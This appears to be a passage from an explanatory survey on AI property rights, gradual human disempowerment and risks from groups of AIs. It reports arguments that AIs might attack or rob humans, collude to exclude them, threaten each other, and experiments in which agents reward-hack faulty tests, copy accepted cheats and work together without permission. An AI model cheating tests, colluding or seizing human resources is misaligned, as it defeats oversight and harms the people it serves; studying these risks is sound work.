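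This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two companies cutting their testing. With the same invented numbers, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 instead of 3.

Threatening to punish the AI would do little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off would be hard to believe, since people might change their minds as AIs became more capable. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations can already do. A contract would be of little use to an AI that could not own anything, and an AI without access to the courts could not enforce it.

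Salib and Goldstein would rely on billions of ordinary deals to keep humans and AIs from destroying each other. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future deals. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

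Suppose trade is worth 0.1 a year to each side, and each side values every year's trade 5% less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, which raises the payoff for peace from 3 to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so peace is now better. A side that expects an attack would still do better to attack too, so rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. If human goods and labour became so unimportant that trade was worth only 0.02 a year to the AIs, peace would be worth 3.4 to them and they would again do better to attack.

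Salib and Goldstein admit that these rights are "not a panacea". They identify several ways conflict could still happen, and think the law may also need to impose duties on AIs. By letting AIs own property, their proposal would allow them to build up wealth and influence, removing a barrier that Grace described. Denying AIs property limits their power at little risk while they are too weak to win a fight, but gives them a reason to start one once they might win.

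Their game also has only two sides. With many AIs, those that profit from trading with people might defend people against an attacker, or join the attack if they expected it to succeed.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi defends property rights for AIs by arguing that they would protect human property in order to protect their own. His argument doesn't assume that human work will be worth anything. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He gives the example of Alaska, where he estimates that all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, but then every state would fear being next, and people would have less reason to work or invest.

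Filan objected that AIs could distinguish AIs that do useful work from humans, who do not. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will become obsolete when better ones arrive. It will then have savings but nothing to sell, like the humans, so it should not want a rule that lets others rob the useless. This argument works only if AI progress continues and old AIs expect that they can't just upgrade themselves. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, and Filan answered that software is much easier to inspect and modify than a brain.

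### The argument that AIs would leave humans out

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the idea that AIs would have to respect human property to keep their own. They argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans would be in danger even if there were many AIs that needed laws among themselves. They are also not sure there would be many AIs, since one might defeat the rest, or several might combine or build a single successor to pursue all their goals.

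Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without making other AIs distrust it, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours. Humans have often respected the property of some groups but not others, and until fairly recently many did not respect even that of people from other cultures.

AIs might also have better ways to trust one another. They could inspect each other's minds for plans to cheat, redesign themselves to make their honesty easier to check, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not join such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. This challenges Assadi's argument, because an old AI need not fear being robbed next if it can confirm that the newer ones will never rob it.

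Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. It is easy to predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, even though nobody can predict when or how the arrangement would end.

The story assumes that the humans in the city don't want to serve the mice. Young children can own valuable property they could never defend, because adults look after it for them and courts punish adults who steal it. If some powerful AIs were reliably loyal to people, they could inspect other AIs, explain what they found and negotiate for their owners. The mice are a better comparison than the children if nobody knows how to make such AIs, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

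### How much bargaining power humans would need

Much of this disagreement is about what would make robbing humans too costly. Leaving aside loyalty or kindness, a group of AIs would gain from taking human property if

value of the property > cost of the fight + value of lost trade + risk to the group's own property.

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends mainly on the trade AIs would lose by attacking humans, so it requires humans to have something worth buying. Hanson and Assadi rely more on the risk to the AIs' own property. Their argument works even if humans are useless as workers, but only if AIs believe that robbing humans would make other AIs or humans more likely to rob them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that superhuman AIs would lose little by attacking or robbing humans, because humans could neither fight well nor offer much in trade, and AIs could check one another's intentions.

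Suppose humans own 5% of the world's wealth and a group of AIs owns 60%. If robbing the humans creates a 10% chance that the group will later lose everything, its expected loss is 6% of the world's wealth. That is more than the 5% it would gain, so the robbery isn't worthwhile even if the humans don't resist. If the AIs can reduce that chance to 1% by inspecting one another's minds, the expected loss falls to 0.6% and the robbery becomes worthwhile. But if humans owned only 0.5%, even a 1% chance would be enough to protect them. A small human share of a very rich economy might therefore be safer than a large one.

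The danger would be greater earlier, when humans still owned most things. If humans held 90% of the world's wealth and the AIs held 10%, the AIs could risk everything they owned and still gain from a successful robbery. People would then need to be able to fight back, or to have work and goods that the AIs still wanted. Assadi pointed out that weaker groups, such as insurgents, can often do serious damage even when they lose. Filan added that richer AIs would have more for people to destroy, although they might also be much better at defending it.

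## Human influence and the behaviour of AI groups, 2025 and 2026

People could lose their bargaining power even if no AI ever attacked or robbed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which each AI does roughly what its user asks and nobody seizes power, yet humans end up with little influence over the economy, the state or culture because none of these depends on them any more.

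### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They think a larger reason is that institutions can't run without people. This is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a government that could run without them.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall, as in the earlier calculation, and companies gain more by selling to one another, as in Critch's production web.

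Governments need people too. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might never refuse, and could detect a protest before it grew.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AIs wrote, recommended and responded to most cultural content, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other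 companies' models.

People normally use one institution to restrain another, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work if the economy, culture and the state all stopped needing people at once. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could still spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

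In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent either outcome.

The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the claim that people will be less well served if they become less useful. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, because voters care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves. But retired people have relatives who work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, hardly anyone would do these things. Their argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all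 assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to countries whose governments get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their people's work. Such a government gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same incentive not to invest in people. They think this incentive would be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it.

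Oil states vary a great deal, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much reason to fear one.

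Norway avoided the problem through good government. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue. The state still needs Norwegians to pay most of its other taxes and to staff its army and ministries. Norway's example is therefore some reason to expect established democracies to handle AI wealth better than autocracies, but it doesn't show what a democracy would do if it didn't need its citizens at all.

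Drago and Laine suggest checking their prediction by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies push that figure towards the share that oil supplies in Norway, or the 75% it supplies in Saudi Arabia, governments will have less reason to invest in people.

Rivalry between countries makes it harder to support citizens by taxing AI companies. A country that taxes these companies heavily could fall behind countries that don't, so governments might keep cutting the taxes and the support they fund. A single world government wouldn't face that pressure, but its citizens couldn't move to another country.

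### Whether slow adoption keeps people in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then other organisations have to change how they work to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

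Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept to this view. In June 2026 they argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. Software engineering is a demanding test of their view because programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

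Figures from 2026 show that AI use is growing quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, while ChatGPT, its main product, had a little over 800 million a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). But these figures are weak evidence of how much control people have handed to AI, since a person who asks for a recipe and a bank manager who lets an AI approve loans each count as one user.

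Slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe could also take decades. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether supervisors would keep real authority. Customers and regulators punish visible failures, so a company has good reason to supervise an AI that might crash a car or lose a client's money. Customers and regulators have less reason to object when supervision shrinks and nothing goes wrong, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to predict what would come after the world they describe, so each account could be right about a different period.

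### Three ways groups of AIs can fail

If people can't supervise every AI, they might use AIs to check one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of AIs can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when AIs have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

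In a conflict, AIs with different goals reach a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, as happens in wars and overfishing. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of language models share fish stocks, pastures and a limit on pollution. Even with the best model, the resource survived in 54% of cases, though models have improved greatly since then.

Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Two shops' pricing programs might both learn to keep prices high, or an AI auditor might ignore fraud by the AI it audits.

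Better AI should reduce miscoordination, because capable systems can explain their plans and predict what others will do. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, since AIs would become better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want from the group. Reducing conflict could also make collusion worse, because the skills that help AIs settle disputes peacefully would help them make deals that leave humans out, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

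The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, is especially worried about threats between AIs. An AI that wants a concession from another can threaten whatever the other cares about most. If the other AI cares about people, the threat may be to make people suffer. If one AI has committed to never giving in and the other to always carrying out its threats, people will suffer even though both AIs would have preferred a deal. Powerful technology could make the number of victims enormous. A single AI in control of the world would have no rival to threaten, so this danger arises mainly in a world of many AIs.

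### How cheating spreads among agents

Experiments now give some evidence of whether AIs restrain one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid recorded the designs and predictions before running the experiments.

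Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed their teammates' earlier code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated.

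Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no other agent copied the planted cheat.

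The accepted cheat may have shown agents that cheating was allowed, how to do it, or both. Changing only the label from "rejected" to "accepted" made agents much more likely to copy the same code, which suggests that they took the label as permission. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because these showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not. The agents didn't need a secret agreement, since each copied something it had seen another agent do.

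Other evidence shows agents acting together more actively. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together without permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them easier to influence.

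Some agents object when others cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which one agent found a way to pass off fake proofs as real. Its method, shared through a library, helped the group clear 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

These results are weaker evidence about AIs with different makers and goals, because the agents in Vaid's live teams and networks were copies of one model, with the same instructions and nothing to gain by exposing a cheat. By contrast, a buyer's AI has a reason to report a supplier's AI for padding its bills, because doing so saves its owner money, so the experiments don't show that rival AIs would collude. Their results do show that adding more copies of a model may add very little protection, which is similar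 to Christiano's fear that similar systems would all fail at once.

Models from different makers might check one another better, but the evidence is mixed. When Vaid showed other models a cheat that had been accepted, every OpenAI model tested and two open models cheated more, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A mixed group might include an honest model, but nobody could be sure in advance which one.

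### The case for keeping power spread out

Some writers want many centres of power even if AIs can't be relied on for protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein took this view in *The Polarity Problem* because they thought some of the AIs would probably side with humanity.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested keeping such a balance through d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. This means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. Where defence is easy, small groups can stay independent without a powerful protector, as Switzerland did behind its mountains. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, better defences make attacks slower and protection quicker to build, so an AI that starts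 late is more likely to survive.

Advocates of open-weight models want developers to publish trained models so that anyone can download and run them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that this would stop a few companies from controlling AI. He expected large institutions, which have more computing power, to hold off small groups of criminals using the same models.

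In autumn 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought illicit access to closed ones. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these break-ins are thought to involve AI.

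The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Those changes are enough to do a lot of harm. Suppose 1% of attempted break-ins succeed. A gang that can afford 1,000 attempts gets into 10 organisations. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, the same budget covers 10,000 attempts and leads to 100 break-ins, even with defences unchanged. Better defences that cut the success rate to 0.1% would bring the number back to 10.

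The Centre also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Buterin's emphasis on defence but counts against Zuckerberg's confidence that institutions with more resources would stay ahead, since many institutions had not taken precautions they already knew about. Restricting open models would have removed one of the attackers' tools, but not their stolen and resold access to closed models.

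Spreading power widely carries a different risk when the weapon is an engineered virus, because societies might not recover from one as they can from most break-ins. If one group can make such a virus and has a 1% chance of releasing it in a decade, the risk of a release is 1%. If 100 groups can make one, each with the same independent chance, the risk of at least one release is about 63%. Vaccines and air filters could make a release far less deadly. Governments could also limit the most dangerous abilities to a few states and companies that watch one another, which would still leave several centres of power.
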